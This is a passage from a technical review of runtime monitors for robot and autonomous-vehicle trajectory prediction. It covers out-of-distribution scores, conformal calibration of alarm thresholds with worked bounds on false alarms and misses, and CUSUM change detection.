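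Even so, 56.8% is only slightly better than guessing, and tuning on OOD data helped the mixture reach it. Wiederer and colleagues chose six components because that number gave the highest AUROC on a development set that included OOD scenes, which a robot's developers may not have. The result may be low partly because the shift was mild. The predictor's average error, weighted by the probability of each forecast, rose only from 1.03 m on normal scenes to 1.23 m on OOD ones, so the predictor probably handled many of the OOD scenes well.

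### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short latent vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. When used as a monitor, it takes an agent's observed path $X$ and outputs a reconstructed path $\hat X$, and the score is the reconstruction error $\lVert X-\hat X\rVert$. A network trained only on normal driving should reconstruct unusual driving poorly.

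In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on about 206,000 real sequences from Argoverse. For the test, a person used a keyboard to steer one car through replayed real traffic. Half of the 160 test sequences contained abnormal driving, such as going the wrong way, leaving the road or abandoning a turn halfway. Each monitor received the last 1.6 seconds of motion. Ranges in the table cover three encoders.

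| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 75–77% | 76–78% |
| Deep SVDD | 69–72% | 85–89% |
| One-class SVM on latent vectors | 50–73% | 82–98% |
| Error of a constant-velocity path | 72% | 81% |

Reconstruction did best here but worse than the latent scores on the simulated highway, so neither approach is reliably better. An FPR@95 of 76% or more would be far too high on real streets.

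Giving the autoencoders the neighbouring cars or the map did not improve their results, even though a wrong-way driver is abnormal only because of the lane. This may be because the score measures only how well the network reconstructs the path. A steady, straight path down the wrong lane is easier to reconstruct than a tight but normal turn. De Vita and colleagues similarly object that it is hard to distinguish complicated motion from abnormal motion with reconstruction methods.

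### Forecasting the past

Neural networks learn by adjusting their internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss. The gradient, which guides these adjustments, measures how the loss would change if each internal number changed slightly. After training, familiar examples should produce small gradients because the network already fits them, and unfamiliar examples should produce large ones. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced a score for image classifiers based on the size of the gradient.

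A trajectory predictor's loss compares the forecast with the agent's true future, which a robot does not have yet. De Vita and colleagues solved this problem by having the network forecast part of the past. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the predictor as usual, then freeze its encoder. The forecasts that the planner receives stay the same.
2. Split the observed past of each agent into two halves. In Shifts, the past consists of 25 positions over five seconds, which gives halves of 12 and 13 positions.
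3. Stretch both halves by interpolation, the first to the length that the encoder expects and the second to the length of a normal forecast. The agent then appears to move more slowly, but the new decoder in the next step learns to allow for this.
4. Train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the encoded first half. It outputs a mixture of normal distributions, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the agent really did.
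5. During operation, compute this loss for each new scene, and then its gradient with respect to the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The length of that gradient is the score.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(X_2\mid z_1),\qquad S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\mathcal L\rVert_2,$$

where $X_2$ is the second half of the past, $z_1$ is the encoded first half, and $h$ is the vector of numbers entering the last layer.

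The monitor doesn't need to know the future, because the agent has already completed both halves by the time the score is computed. But the score therefore describes only the agent's past behavior. As with any score based on past positions, the monitor cannot use it to detect the charging pedestrian until the pedestrian has started running.

A simplified case shows how the gradient can contain information that the loss does not. Let the decoder output one normal distribution in one dimension, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let its last layer pass on $h$ unchanged as the mean. If the true position is $y$, then, apart from a constant,

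$$\mathcal L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma,\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h}\right|=\frac{|y-\mu|}{\sigma^2}.$$

An error of 1 m with a $\sigma$ of 1 m gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, while an error of 0.41 m with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 m gives about the same loss but a gradient of about 10. The gradient is largest when the network predicts a small $\sigma$ and is wrong, even if the error in metres is small.

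The same formula suggests that the score might fail when the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The network's errors are then typically about as large as $\sigma$, so the gradient is about $1/\sigma$. An unfamiliar scene for which the network correctly predicts a large $\sigma$ would therefore get a lower score than a familiar one.

### How well the gradient score detects shifts

On Shifts, the gradient score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, using the same pre-trained predictor as the Gaussian mixture that had scored 56.8%. Two earlier ensembles of five networks had scored 52.1% and 50.9%, no better than single networks of the same types (52.8% and 51.8%). The gradient score is a large improvement, but it still ranks a random normal scene above a random OOD scene 29% of the time. De Vita and colleagues do not report FPR@95.

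They also tested which parts of the method matter by changing the task the new decoder learns and the quantity used as the score. The masked autoencoder in the table fills in positions removed at random from the path.

| Task | Loss | Gradient at last layer | Gradient at latent vector | Gradient of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole past | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in random gaps | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
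| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The loss was useless as a detection score for every task, which means that the decoder performed each task about as well in a new city as in Moscow. The last-layer gradient worked well for forecasting but was just as useless as the loss for the two reconstruction tasks.

For Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each kind of motion they had removed from the training data. They compared the gradient with three scores fitted to the predictor's latent vectors.

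| Removed from training | Kernel density | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Top speed above the median | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

These results are less solid than they look. De Vita and colleagues report that OOD cases on Argoverse often had smaller gradients than normal ones, the opposite of what they found on Shifts, and that results varied noticeably between training runs. Treating larger gradients as a sign of unfamiliarity would tend to push the AUROC on Argoverse below 50%, so the figures above 70% seem to depend on treating smaller gradients as the sign instead. A robot's developers would need OOD examples to know which direction to use. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. Another possible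 cause is that the decoder's predictions were less confident on the removed manoeuvres, which would shrink the gradient as in the simplified case.

Image research also disagrees on whether gradients grow or shrink on unfamiliar inputs. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, note that one earlier group expected larger gradients, while the 2021 image method relies on smaller ones. The 2021 score multiplies the size of the last layer's inputs by the distance of the predicted class probabilities from a uniform distribution. Igoe and colleagues found that this distance alone, with no gradient, reached an average AUROC of 93.5% over six pairs of image datasets, against 90.6% for the last-layer gradient. For trajectories, De Vita and colleagues' ablation shows that the gradient outperforms the loss, but they did not test simpler combinations of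 error and predicted variance, which might do as well.

Their last test was about collisions. In a highway simulator, they trained driving policies for merging, crossing an intersection and using a roundabout, and trained the monitor on 10,000 runs without a crash. They then computed the score in 1,000 safe runs and, one second before impact, in 1,000 runs that ended in a collision. For merging, the gradient and a plain autoencoder both reached 99.9%. At the intersection, the gradient reached 96.1%, an isolation forest 67.9% and the autoencoder 64.3%. At the roundabout, the figures were 95.8%, 91.1% and 85.1%.

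The score took 3 to 4 ms to compute, fast enough to use while driving. Whether a second's warning is enough depends on speed. One second before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car traveling at 10 m/s is 10 m away and needs 7 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, it is 20 m away and needs 29 m. The collisions also involved simulated traffic and a learned driving policy, so the test is weak evidence of how the score would respond to a reckless human driver.

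### Why low density misleads

A density depends on the units and variables that describe the data. For example, if a density fitted to walking speeds is 0.20 at 0.5 m/s and 0.05 at 2.5 m/s, the slow walker looks more familiar than the jogger. Describing the same people by pace, in seconds per metre, reverses the ranking. Converting a density from speed $v$ to pace $1/v$ multiplies it by $v^2$, which gives 0.05 for the slow walker and 0.31 for the jogger.

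In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) discuss how changing the way a file stores colour can change which images count as OOD. They also reproduced an earlier finding that networks trained on one set of images can give higher likelihoods to a different set. For example, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, apparently because simple images get high likelihoods whatever the training data. Simple motion, such as driving straight at a steady speed, might get a high density for the same reason, even in the wrong lane. Dauncey and colleagues proved that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a network's parameters does not depend on the choice of variables, such as how colour is stored, which is one argument for using gradients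 instead of likelihoods.

Even a perfect density estimate would measure only how rare an input is. *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models* (Ding and Zhao, 2024) tested how strongly the rarity of a motion is linked to prediction error. It fitted normalizing flows to 2,000 highway trajectories, each with three seconds of past and five of future, and measured the errors of separate predictors. One predictor's average error at five seconds was 4.5 m across all trajectories and 6.5 m on the 5% with the rarest pasts. That 5% contained only 12% of the worst-predicted cases, compared with the 5% expected from a random sample of the same size.

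The error was much larger, 9.4 m, on trajectories that began ordinarily but were rare as a whole, such as when a car suddenly braked or abandoned a lane change. A density fitted to the past part of trajectories cannot flag these cases in time.

Rarity is also a poor predictor of danger. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) scored about 29,000 five-second highway scenes by the largest prediction error in each and used an isolation forest to flag the most unusual. The rank correlation between the score and the shortest time to collision (the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed) was only −0.24, where −1 would mean that the most unusual scenes were always the closest to a crash.

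The prediction errors flagged 1,932 of the 3,507 scenes in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds and missed the other 1,575 (45%). Following closely at a steady speed, for example, is dangerous but easy to predict. In 900 of the 2,832 flagged scenes, the time to collision never fell below 1.5 seconds. Some of these scenes may have been harmless, but time to collision is an incomplete measure of danger. It missed one scene in which a car drifted sideways and the driver behind had to brake abruptly.

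## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

None of these scores has a natural cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar cases. In the simulated crossing, Contreras and colleagues raised an alarm when the disagreement among their ten networks exceeded 0.012, a threshold specific to their predictor. They chose it using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to keep one kind of mistake below a chosen rate on average. The method works with any score, good or bad, however the scores are distributed, but it assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

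### The ranking argument

Suppose a robot's developers hold out $N$ examples of normal behaviour as a calibration set and compute the score of each. They sort the scores, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(N)}$, and use the $K$-th smallest as the threshold. Then a new normal example arrives. If it is exchangeable with the calibration examples, every ordering of the $N+1$ examples is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Without ties, it lies at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the $K$ lowest of the $N+1$ scores:

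$$P(s_{\text{new}}\le s_{(K)})=\frac{K}{N+1},\qquad P(\text{false alarm})=1-\frac{K}{N+1}.$$

Ties can only lower the false alarm rate.

With nine examples and the threshold at the highest of their scores ($N=9$, $K=9$), a new normal case raises a false alarm only if its score is the highest of all ten, which has a probability of 10%. This exact 10% error rate comes from nine examples, not the ten that Contreras and colleagues state. With ten examples, the closest possible rates are 1/11 and 2/11. For the crossing, they used $N=100$ and $K=97$, which leaves four of the 101 possible ranks above the threshold and gives a false alarm rate of 4/101, or just under 4%.

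To keep the false alarm rate at or below a chosen $\varepsilon$, developers set $K=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. The lowest $\varepsilon$ they can usefully choose is $1/(N+1)$, so a 1% rate requires at least 99 examples. For any lower $\varepsilon$, $K$ is larger than $N$, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Successive positions of one walking person are not exchangeable because their order carries information, so Contreras and colleagues took one random moment from each of 100 recorded pedestrians.

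However, their networks had trained on the other moments of those same 100 recordings. A new pedestrian probably resembles the training data a little less than the calibration pedestrians did, which would push the actual false alarm rate above 4%. When they calibrated a monitor for Trajectron++, the larger predictor, they avoided this problem by holding out 100 whole scenes.

### What one calibration set guarantees

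The 4% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. In practice they draw one set and fix the threshold, and their robot then has its own false alarm rate, which may be higher or lower. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how far it can stray. Call the share of normal cases at or below the threshold the coverage. If the scores are independent and continuous, then over repeated draws of the calibration set

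$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(K,\;N+1-K),$$

a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean $K/(N+1)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the reason: only ranks matter, so one can replace the scores by random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the $K$-th smallest of $N$ such numbers has exactly this distribution.

For $N=100$ and $K=97$, the coverage has a mean of 96.0% and a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. About one calibration set in seven gives a false alarm rate above 6%. The rate varies much more with smaller sets. With nine examples and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate has a 13% chance of exceeding 20%. With 30 calibration points and a 90% coverage target, the chance of getting less than 85% coverage is about 15%, according to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026). *A Gentle Introduction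 to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 points, which typically keep the coverage between 88% and 92% for the same target.

Contreras and colleagues print the two parameters in the reverse order, as $\mathrm{Beta}(N+1-K,\,K)$. With their numbers, that distribution has a mean of 4%, so it describes the false alarm rate, not the coverage. The slip is easy to make because some papers count down from the highest score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does this, so a formula that looks the same is correct there. Contreras and colleagues' simulations support the order given here. In 3,000 trials, each with a fresh calibration set of 100 synthetic trajectories, the measured coverage closely followed a Beta distribution with a mean of 96%.

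Developers who want a promise about their own calibration set can ask for one that holds with, say, 95% confidence. The false alarm rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if too few calibration scores, at most $N-K$, came from the most extreme $\varepsilon$ share of normal behaviour. This has the binomial probability

$$P(\text{false alarm rate}>\varepsilon)=P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(N,\varepsilon)\le N-K\bigr).$$

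For $N=100$, $K=97$ and $\varepsilon=4\%$, the probability is 43%, so a monitor calibrated on a set like the one for the crossing has a fair chance of exceeding its nominal false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 100 scores lowers the probability to 1.7%, but the monitor then misses more out-of-distribution cases.

Papers in other fields make the same criticism of the average guarantee. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions its relevance to a clinic that has drawn an unlucky calibration set, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) considers the problem worst for safety-critical systems with little data. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the confidence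 version because its calibration set stays fixed while the car drives. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency can lie from the true probability, which is simpler than the binomial formula but much looser. With this bound, 100 examples would not be enough to guarantee an error rate below 12% at 95% confidence.

### Normal examples bound false alarms, dangerous ones bound misses

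Calibration on normal examples limits false alarms but does not limit misses. If the score were a random number, the rule with $N=100$ and $K=97$ would still give a false alarm rate of 4%, and the monitor would miss 96% of abnormal cases. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that they could only measure, not guarantee, how many charging pedestrians their monitor catches.

The ranking argument applies equally to a calibration set of dangerous examples. The threshold then limits the share of dangers that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. Developers with enough examples of both kinds can calibrate on each separately.

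Mixing the two kinds in one calibration set doesn't control either rate. Vovk showed this with a spam filter that could output "email", "spam", both or neither for each message. With one mixed calibration set and a 5% target, the true label was missing from the output for 3.6% of ordinary email and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. Calibrating separately on email and spam brought both figures to about 5%.

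For a robot near people, a bound on misses is usually more useful than a bound on false alarms, because a miss may cause a collision, while a false alarm may cause only a needless slowdown. But calibrating a bound on misses requires dangerous examples, which are rare and unsafe to collect on the street.

### A warning system with a bounded miss rate

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed how to bound misses with a few dozen dangerous examples. Their main application is a system that alerts a driver when another road user is about to come too close. It looks for danger and not for unfamiliarity, but the same calibration would work for an unfamiliarity score. The procedure is as follows:

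1. Collect past situations that turned out to be dangerous, meaning that the true distance to another agent later fell below a chosen limit.
2. For each one, compute the distance that the trajectory predictor had forecast. These $M$ predicted distances are the calibration set.
3. In a new situation, compute the predicted distance and count how many of the $M$ calibration distances are smaller. If some are exactly equal, add a random number of those to the count.
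4. Call the count $c$, and raise an alarm if
$$\frac{c+1}{M+1}\le 1-\varepsilon.$$

A short predicted distance signals danger, so this monitor raises its alarm below a threshold and not above it.

The proof assumes that the new situation is dangerous and exchangeable with the $M$ earlier ones. The count $c$ is then equally likely to take each value from 0 to $M$. The system stays silent only for the highest values, so it misses the danger with probability at most $\varepsilon+1/(M+1)$. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon^*$, developers therefore set $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*-1/(M+1)$. With 29 dangerous examples and a target of 5%, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.7%, and the system stays silent only if the new predicted distance is longer than all 29, which has a 1 in 30 chance of happening in a dangerous situation.

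This bound holds however inaccurate the predictor is, because the calibration distances reflect its errors. If it often forecasts a large gap before a near miss, some of those distances are long, and the system has to raise alarms at long predicted distances too.

With too few dangerous examples, the guarantee forces the system to raise alarms almost all the time. Luo and colleagues proved that any system that uses only the ranking of the predicted distances, and that guarantees a miss rate of $\varepsilon^*$, must satisfy

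$$\text{false alarm rate}\ge 1-(M+1)\,\varepsilon^*.$$

Suppose there are nine dangerous examples and the target miss rate is 5%. A new danger is equally likely to take any of ten ranks, so a system that stays silent for even one rank misses 10% of dangers. To halve this, the system must raise an alarm at random half the time when that rank occurs. At best, all harmless cases fall in that same rank, so at least 50% of them also raise an alarm. With four examples the minimum false alarm rate is 75%, and with 19 or more the formula no longer sets a minimum.

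### Results on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the system on two sets of driving recordings, with Trajectron++ as the predictor. They weighted the distances so that agents in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. The nuScenes set has 952 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft set has about 16,000 25-second scenes. Because trajectories within a scene are correlated, the team drew one at random from each scene. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

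On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound at every setting, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Results on Lyft, with about 50 dangerous examples, were similar. Deleting harmless examples to raise the share of dangerous ones in the calibration data hardly changed performance, because the threshold depends only on the dangerous ones. A developer can therefore seek out dangerous scenes without invalidating the guarantee, provided the scenes contain the kind of danger that the robot will meet.

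Randomly dividing the examples into calibration and test sets makes them exchangeable by construction. The tests therefore confirm the mathematics and show that predicted distance is a good score on these recordings, but they do not show that future dangers will resemble the recorded ones.

False alarm rates were higher in a second application, where the system used a neural network's estimate of the chance of success to warn of failed grasps by a robot arm. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and raised an alarm for 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of failures and raised an alarm for 4% of successful grasps. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but 90% to 95% of successful grasps raised an alarm. A guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't show that a monitor can recognise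 danger, and it means little without the false alarm rate.

### Why 29 examples can replace 600

The standard way to certify a miss rate is to test a fixed alarm rule on $M$ dangerous examples and add a safety margin to the observed rate. With Hoeffding's inequality, a claim that the true miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, made with confidence $1-\delta$, requires

$$M\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

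even if the rule caught every example. For a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence this comes to about 600. Luo and colleagues recommend $1.5/\varepsilon-1$ examples, which is 29.

Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from conformal prediction. The inequality allows for the large fluctuations of a rate near 50%, but a rate near zero fluctuates much less. Vovk calls the bound "somewhat crude" and also gives the exact binomial version. If the threshold catches all $M$ calibration examples, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is only $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, which for $\varepsilon=5\%$ falls below 5% at $M=59$. The table gives the number of dangerous examples that each kind of guarantee requires when the threshold catches all of them.

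| Guarantee | Miss rate of 5% | Miss rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets, bare minimum | 19 | 99 |
| On average, with the margin that Luo and colleagues recommend | 29 | 149 |
| With 95% confidence, exact binomial | 59 | 299 |
| With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality | about 600 | about 15,000 |

Using 59 examples instead of 29 gives a stronger guarantee, one about the particular system and not only the average. With 29 examples the miss rate is 3.3% on average, but there is a 23% chance that the particular 29 produce a system that misses more than 5% of dangers. Luo and colleagues present the need for $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples as a general feature of the standard approach, but the binomial row shows that the number needed for confidence about one system grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. So for a robot that will use one threshold for years, the extra 30 examples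 seem well worth collecting.

In their results on Lyft with $\varepsilon$ set to 6%, the variance of the miss rate across the 100 random divisions was 0.0014. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the 6%, although they describe the variance as very low. Some of that spread must come from the limited number of dangerous test examples.

The average guarantee has the advantage of assuming less. It holds for each new case individually, even if the new cases are correlated, as several moments from one drive would be. The confidence guarantee assumes that new cases are independent, but it also describes how misses are spread over many cases, which matters more to a fleet operator than to one driver.

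### Learning the alarm from people who press stop

Luo and colleagues needed a formula for danger, such as a minimum distance. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead. A person watches simulated runs of the robot and stops any that start to look unsafe. The monitor stores the robot's state at each stop, for example its position, orientation and velocity, and later raises an alarm whenever the current state is within distance $r$ of a stored one.

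To choose $r$, Feldman and colleagues measure the distance from each of the $N$ stored states to its nearest neighbour among the others, sort these distances and take the $K$-th smallest. Every stored state is used both to define danger and to calibrate, so none has to be held out. Strictly, the ranking argument requires recomputing each distance with the new state included. An extra neighbour can only shorten a distance, so skipping this step makes $r$ the same or larger, and the miss rate the same or lower. A refined score reduces false alarms by also subtracting the distance to the nearest state recorded in a safe run.

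The bound on misses at a single step also holds for a whole run. The monitor misses a dangerous run only if it raises no alarm at any step, including the step at which the person would have pressed stop. The calibration limits the chance of a missed alarm at that step, and the earlier checks can only reduce the chance of missing the run.

In one test, a simulated quadcopter flew across a room with four obstacles unknown to its planner, and it crashed in 52% of the demonstration runs. Using 25 unsafe examples and a target miss rate of 20%, the warning system prevented all collisions in 50 further runs. In a second test, a quadcopter had to fly through a gate using a camera. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. Across 20 random splits of these flights, each with 30 unsafe flights for calibration, the average miss rate stayed below the target.

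Both tests involved fixed obstacles, and Feldman and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work. The guarantee also depends on what the person who pressed stop considered unsafe. If two people disagree about this, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate alarm for each person and combining the two.

Other robot monitors are also calibrated on dangerous runs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses runs that ended in a spill to set the threshold for intervening. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates on the moment in each run that is hardest to detect. With the chosen probability, its monitor detects every moment in a run that it should, which is a stricter guarantee than one alarm per run.

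### Correlated moments and repeated checks

Developers can easily collect thousands of calibration moments from a few recordings, but these add much less information than the same number of moments from separate recordings. Ramos and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which all moments from one recording have practically the same score. The calibration set then behaves as if it contained one example per recording. For example, with 1,000 moments from ten pedestrians, 100 from each, the usual formula for a 4% false alarm rate gives $K=961$, which sets the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring pedestrian. A new pedestrian exceeds that score with probability 1/11, so the false alarm rate is 9% on average, more than twice the target.

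Drawing one moment per pedestrian repairs the calibration set, but the guarantee then covers only one check of each new pedestrian. A robot checks many times. If every check has a 4% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is

$$1-0.96^{20}\approx 56\%.$$

Successive checks usually overlap in the motion they use, so false alarms tend to cluster, and fewer normal trajectories are flagged than if the checks were independent. The Trajectron++ monitor that flagged 14% of normal trajectories was calibrated for a false-alarm rate of about 4% per check. A pedestrian in view for a full scene is checked 41 times, so with independent checks the monitor would have flagged 81% of such trajectories.

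To fix this, developers usually calibrate on whole runs. They record $N$ normal runs, keep only the highest score from each, and apply the ranking argument to these $N$ maxima. A new run raises a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the bound covers all the checks together, however strongly they are correlated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves the bound for runs no longer than those in the calibration set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) first smooths the scores over 50 time steps, so that a brief spike does not set the maximum.

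Calibrating on maxima raises the threshold, which delays alarms and increases misses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls such a constant threshold simple but conservative, and describes another that varies during a run. A street robot's work also does not divide naturally into runs. If developers treat each encounter with a pedestrian as a run and calibrate for a 4% false-alarm rate, a robot that meets 100 pedestrians an hour will raise about four false alarms an hour.

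### Dangers missing from the calibration set

A bound on misses covers only dangers like those in the calibration set. Feldman and colleagues tested this with their simulated quadcopter by varying how often it started on each side of the room, which affected the obstacles it tended to hit. When the calibration examples included collisions on both sides, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target, whatever the mix during testing. But when one side was missing from the examples, the miss rate rose steeply as collisions there became more common. A monitor that misses 5% of known dangers and all dangers of a new kind will miss about 29% overall if the new kind makes up a quarter of the total.

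They also give a worst-case bound. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between past and future dangers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Then

$$\text{miss rate}\le\varepsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

(The printed theorem has its inequality reversed, but the proof gives this direction.) With 25 examples and a 5% target, a distance $d$ of 0.1 allows a miss rate of up to 23%. Developers cannot compute $d$ in advance, because it depends on dangers that have not happened yet.

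Changes in ordinary behaviour weaken the bound on false alarms in the same way. Ramos and colleagues calculated that if prediction errors follow a normal distribution and become 10% larger after calibration, a nominal false alarm rate of 10% rises to about 13%. Adaptive and robust versions of conformal prediction are designed to correct for such shifts.

Luo and colleagues argue that recalibrating after a shift is practical because the method needs few examples. That is reasonable for a new city or season, where recordings accumulate quickly. For a new kind of danger, such as pedestrians who run at cars, a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 examples. These would have to come from real incidents or from a simulator whose pedestrians run at cars the way real people do.

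## Detecting a change from a run of prediction errors

A conformal threshold applies to one score at a time, or to the highest score of a run. If behaviour changes slightly but lastingly, every score may stay below the threshold even though the scores together are strong evidence of a change. Sequential tests add up this evidence over time. They come from factory quality control, where a worn machine can make every part slightly too large without any one part standing out. In robots, these tests are often applied to the trajectory predictor's errors.

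### How moderate errors add up

Guo and Su measured an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.17 m in familiar traffic and 2.89 m after behaviour shifts, averaged over three sets of driving recordings and two predictors. Suppose a predictor's errors have these means and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m in both cases. A single error of 3.1 m is then weak evidence of a shift, because about 3% of errors in familiar traffic are at least that large. At ten errors per second, one would occur roughly every four seconds.

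The likelihood ratio $L(e)=g(e)/f(e)$ measures the strength of the evidence, where $f$ is the density of familiar errors and $g$ is the density of shifted ones. In this example its logarithm is

$$\log L(e)=1.72\,(e-2.03),$$

where 1.72 m is the distance between the two means and 2.03 m is the point halfway between them. An error of 3.1 m is 6.3 times as likely after the shift as before it. For errors of 2.6 and 2.9 m, the ratios are 2.7 and 4.5. If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so these three errors in a row are 75 times as likely after the shift. A single error would have to reach 4.5 m to be equally strong evidence.

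The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, adds the logarithms and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log L(e_t)\bigr),\qquad W_0=0.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Suppose the shift begins at the third of these five errors:

| Error | Log likelihood ratio | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | −1.77 | 0 |
| 1.3 m | −1.26 | 0 |
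| 2.6 m | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3.1 m | 1.84 | 2.82 |
| 2.9 m | 1.50 | 4.32 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at the third shifted error. Without the floor at zero, a minute of familiar traffic would lower the sum to nearly −900, and it would take another minute of shifted errors to bring it back up.

This test raises a false alarm roughly every 260 steps and takes about three and a half steps on average to detect the shift. A monitor that judged each error separately would need a threshold of 3.8 m to raise false alarms as rarely, and it would take about six steps to detect the shift. The advantage is larger for small shifts. Veeravalli and Banerjee (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012) plotted a sequence whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change can't be seen in the plot, but a related test that also accumulates evidence detected it after about 500 observations.

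### Detection delay and mean time to false alarm

The detection delay of a sequential test is the time from the change to the alarm, and its mean time to false alarm (MTFA) is the average time until it raises an alarm when nothing changes. In this field, the false alarm rate is the reciprocal of the MTFA. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) interprets this rate as the frequency of false alarms if the test restarts after each one. It is a rate per step, whereas elsewhere the term means the share of normal cases that raise an alarm.

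No test with a required MTFA has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains in a history of the subject. Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 to compare tests by their worst case. If the change comes at time $\nu$ and the alarm at time $\tau$, the worst-case average detection delay is

$$\mathrm{WADD}(\tau)=\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb E_\nu\bigl[(\tau-\nu)^+\mid e_1,\dots,e_{\nu-1}\bigr].$$

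It takes the average delay for the time of change and the preceding errors that make that delay longest. For CUSUM, the worst case is that $W$ is zero when the change comes, so researchers can measure this delay by starting every simulated run with the change. Moustakides later proved that no test with the same MTFA has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided the errors are independent and both distributions are known.

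A threshold of $b$ guarantees an MTFA of at least $e^b$ steps, and the delay is roughly

$$\frac{b}{D},\qquad D=\mathbb E_g[\log L(e)],$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that each shifted error contributes. In the example, $D$ is $1.72^2/2$, or about 1.5. A threshold of 4 guarantees only 55 steps between false alarms, although the actual average is near 260. To guarantee an average of one hour at ten errors per second, the threshold must be 10.5, and the delay is then about eight steps. So a guarantee 650 times as long costs only four or five more steps.

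Even with a mean time to false alarm (MTFA) of one hour, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten minutes is about 15%, because the waiting time is roughly exponentially distributed. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports an argument that for many surveillance tasks the chance of a false alarm within a fixed window is a better measure than the MTFA.

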